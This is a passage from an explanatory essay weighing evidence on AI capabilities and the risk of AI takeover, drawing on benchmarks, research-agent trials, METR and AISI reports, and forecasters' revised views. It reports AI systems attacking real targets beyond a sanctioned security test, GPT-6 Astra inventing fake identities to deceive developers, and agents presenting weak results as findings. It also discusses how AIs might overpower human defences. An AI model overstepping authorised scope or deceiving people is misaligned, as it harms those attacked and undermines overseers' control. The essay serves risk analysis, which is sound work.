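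OpenAI warns that the trend may partly reflect changes in what researchers hand over to AI. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, and thought people were better than AI at choosing which directions to pursue. One staff member wasn't at all sure that this advantage would last.

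In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks these data discredit the famous charts. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after generously adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR expected some of this gap, since its times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, which could well come from the messiness of real work. But OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so a large gap today doesn't imply slow progress.

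AI systems have scored low on other tests of realistic work too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six leading models on its own employees' tasks, and none met its standard for staff (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The best agent completed 12% of GDPx, a set of long tasks from 11 fields, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters lowered some of those scores. The companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, which gives them a reason to choose tasks that AI can't yet do.

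Even when AI does speed up part of a job, the rest can hold up the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Suppose that coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Releases would then rise by

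1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) − 1 ≈ 30%.

Instant coding would raise them by only 56%, unless testing the software and deciding what to build also became faster. These shares are invented to fit the result, but they show how a large gain in one skill can have a modest effect.

#### Research without supervision

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, extra computing power for experiments and free use of the web. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

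The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas were close to the original authors'. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They left more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for review dozens of times. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, and none recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats but kept the same unpromising approach. This matters for estimating how often AIs can repair their mistakes, because noticing a mistake is useful only if the AI can also think of something better to do.

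Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan have long argued that AI's effects will be slow, so some readers may suspect that the test was biased towards that view. But a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways. METR found a similar weakness in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

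#### Help without independence

AI that can't run a project alone may still speed up the people running it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, although staff still used AI mainly as an assistant.

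Outsiders can't properly verify this conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measure also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If METR is right, the failures of unsupervised agents aren't a sign that progress will soon stall, because people can supply the judgement the agents lack.

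### AI against opposition

Most evidence about how well AI achieves goals against opposition comes from computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for AI to attack. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, represents a company with valuable research. AISI didn't deliberately plant a way in, as it had with earlier networks. It spent five months on Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

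Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. As recently as April, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, the notable success was by Claude Mythos Preview, on an easier network with a complicated but known route. The simulation's designers expected failure, so the Astra models' success should raise forecasts of AI's hacking ability considerably.

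The result is much weaker evidence of how AI would fare against people. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models ran without the safeguards that public users face. A setup error also gave them more access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the network had automated protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

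Active defenders could greatly reduce an AI's chance of success. An AI that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its mistakes has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps. If half its mistakes alert someone who shuts it down before it can repair them, that chance falls to 58%. But an attacker can often try again elsewhere. If an AI has a 10% chance of getting into each of 20 organisations, and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of getting into at least one.

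AI systems have also carried out attacks outside simulations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and this was not the only case that year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to several incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets when people had asked them only to complete a security test. In AISI's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra also invented fake identities to deceive software developers. Another AI simulated the whole scenario, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model will try than of whether real developers would be fooled. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack that left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. Such attacks can do serious damage even if an AI has no prospect of taking over.

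Disempowering humanity would require far more than entering a network. An AI would have to gain control of things such as power supplies, factories and armed forces, and keep it after people noticed and could respond by disconnecting machines, restoring backups and no longer maintaining the computers it ran on. An attacker looking for one weak organisation benefits from having many targets, but an AI trying to disempower everyone has to overcome many defences. If it had a 90% chance of beating each of ten independent defences, it would have only a 35% chance of beating them all. No experiment or incident has come close to testing whether an AI could disempower humanity, so forecasters have to rely much more on argument.

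### Is intelligence enough to overpower humanity?

In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could take over by sheer numbers, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy. He estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies shared a goal, they could earn money, recruit human allies and make scientific advances. They could partly make up for having no bodies by paying or persuading people to act for them. Once they had secured a place to run their own computers, people might be unable to switch them off.

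Recent evidence makes parts of this story easier to believe. At the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, a thousand attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, which large companies and many criminal groups could afford. Agents have also worked together in a real attack. But those agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and hundreds of millions of copies would need an enormous number of chips, which people own and supply with electricity. Many copies of an AI with poor judgement may also all make the same mistake.

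The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman replied to views like Karnofsky's in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They argue that AI can become far better than people at short-term tasks with clear feedback. But they think the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence soon stops helping much with strategies that span years, just as a better computer can extend a weather forecast by only so many days. They also note that successful leaders aren't generally the most intellectually gifted people.

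Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI with its own long-term plan would face people aided by AI tools that pursue short-term goals in hacking, research and everything else. To win, the AI would need a large advantage from strategic ability alone, and they doubt it could get one.

The agents' failures at open-ended research fit this picture fairly well, since their technical skills were much better than their judgement. But Karnofsky's side has a good answer on planning, which is that an AI doesn't need to predict events years ahead if it can respond to each one faster than people can. The defence that Barak and Edelman describe also requires trustworthy tools. If the AI systems that guard a network share the attacker's goals, or are too unreliable to guard it, people have fewer advantages than it seems. Barak and Edelman's case that an AI would find it hard to achieve goals against opposition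 therefore depends partly on people being able to specify goals well enough, at least for short-term tools.

Real-world data on how well AI systems achieve goals with human help are also relevant to takeover, because an AI that does most of a company's work already has access to its systems. Companies now have reason to keep people involved because agents are unreliable, but that reason weakens as success rates rise.

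### Have forecasters changed their minds?

Many forecasters have revised how soon they expect powerful AI. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week is near the top of the range she had considered likely, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

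METR's findings at Anthropic surprised other specialists too. The team that investigated the company hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks an "intelligence explosion" is likely in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes them both, describes Christiano's view as an outlier even among people who worry about takeover.

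Most of these people were already worried, so their alarm is weak evidence of what forecasters who expected slow progress now believe. Mother Jones reports that some more sceptical observers have partly changed their minds. Others haven't. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by models' weakness on open-ended tasks. The commentator Richard Hanania also sees AI as a normal technology. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he trusts markets more than capability charts and cites Naam's criticism of the charts. Forecasters have revised their dates much more often than they have given new estimates of catastrophe, and a shorter timeline doesn't by itself imply a particular change in the overall estimate.

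How far someone's total probability of catastrophe should rise depends on why it was low. David Wallace, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave powerful AI by 2070 a probability of 10%. If recent progress persuaded him to raise that to 50%, and none of his other beliefs changed, his total would rise from about 2% to about 10%. The superforecasters who reviewed the same premises were already fairly confident that people would be able to build powerful AI and have strong incentives to. If they became certain of both, the product of their median answers would rise only from about 0.2% to 0.3%.

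Their product was low mainly because they gave the disempowerment premise a probability of 5%. Zero Energy gives them some reason to raise that figure, since an AI that can break into well-protected networks would be harder to contain. But it doesn't show how governments and companies would respond to such an AI. Even if they doubled the 5% and were certain of the first two premises, their product would be only about 0.6%.
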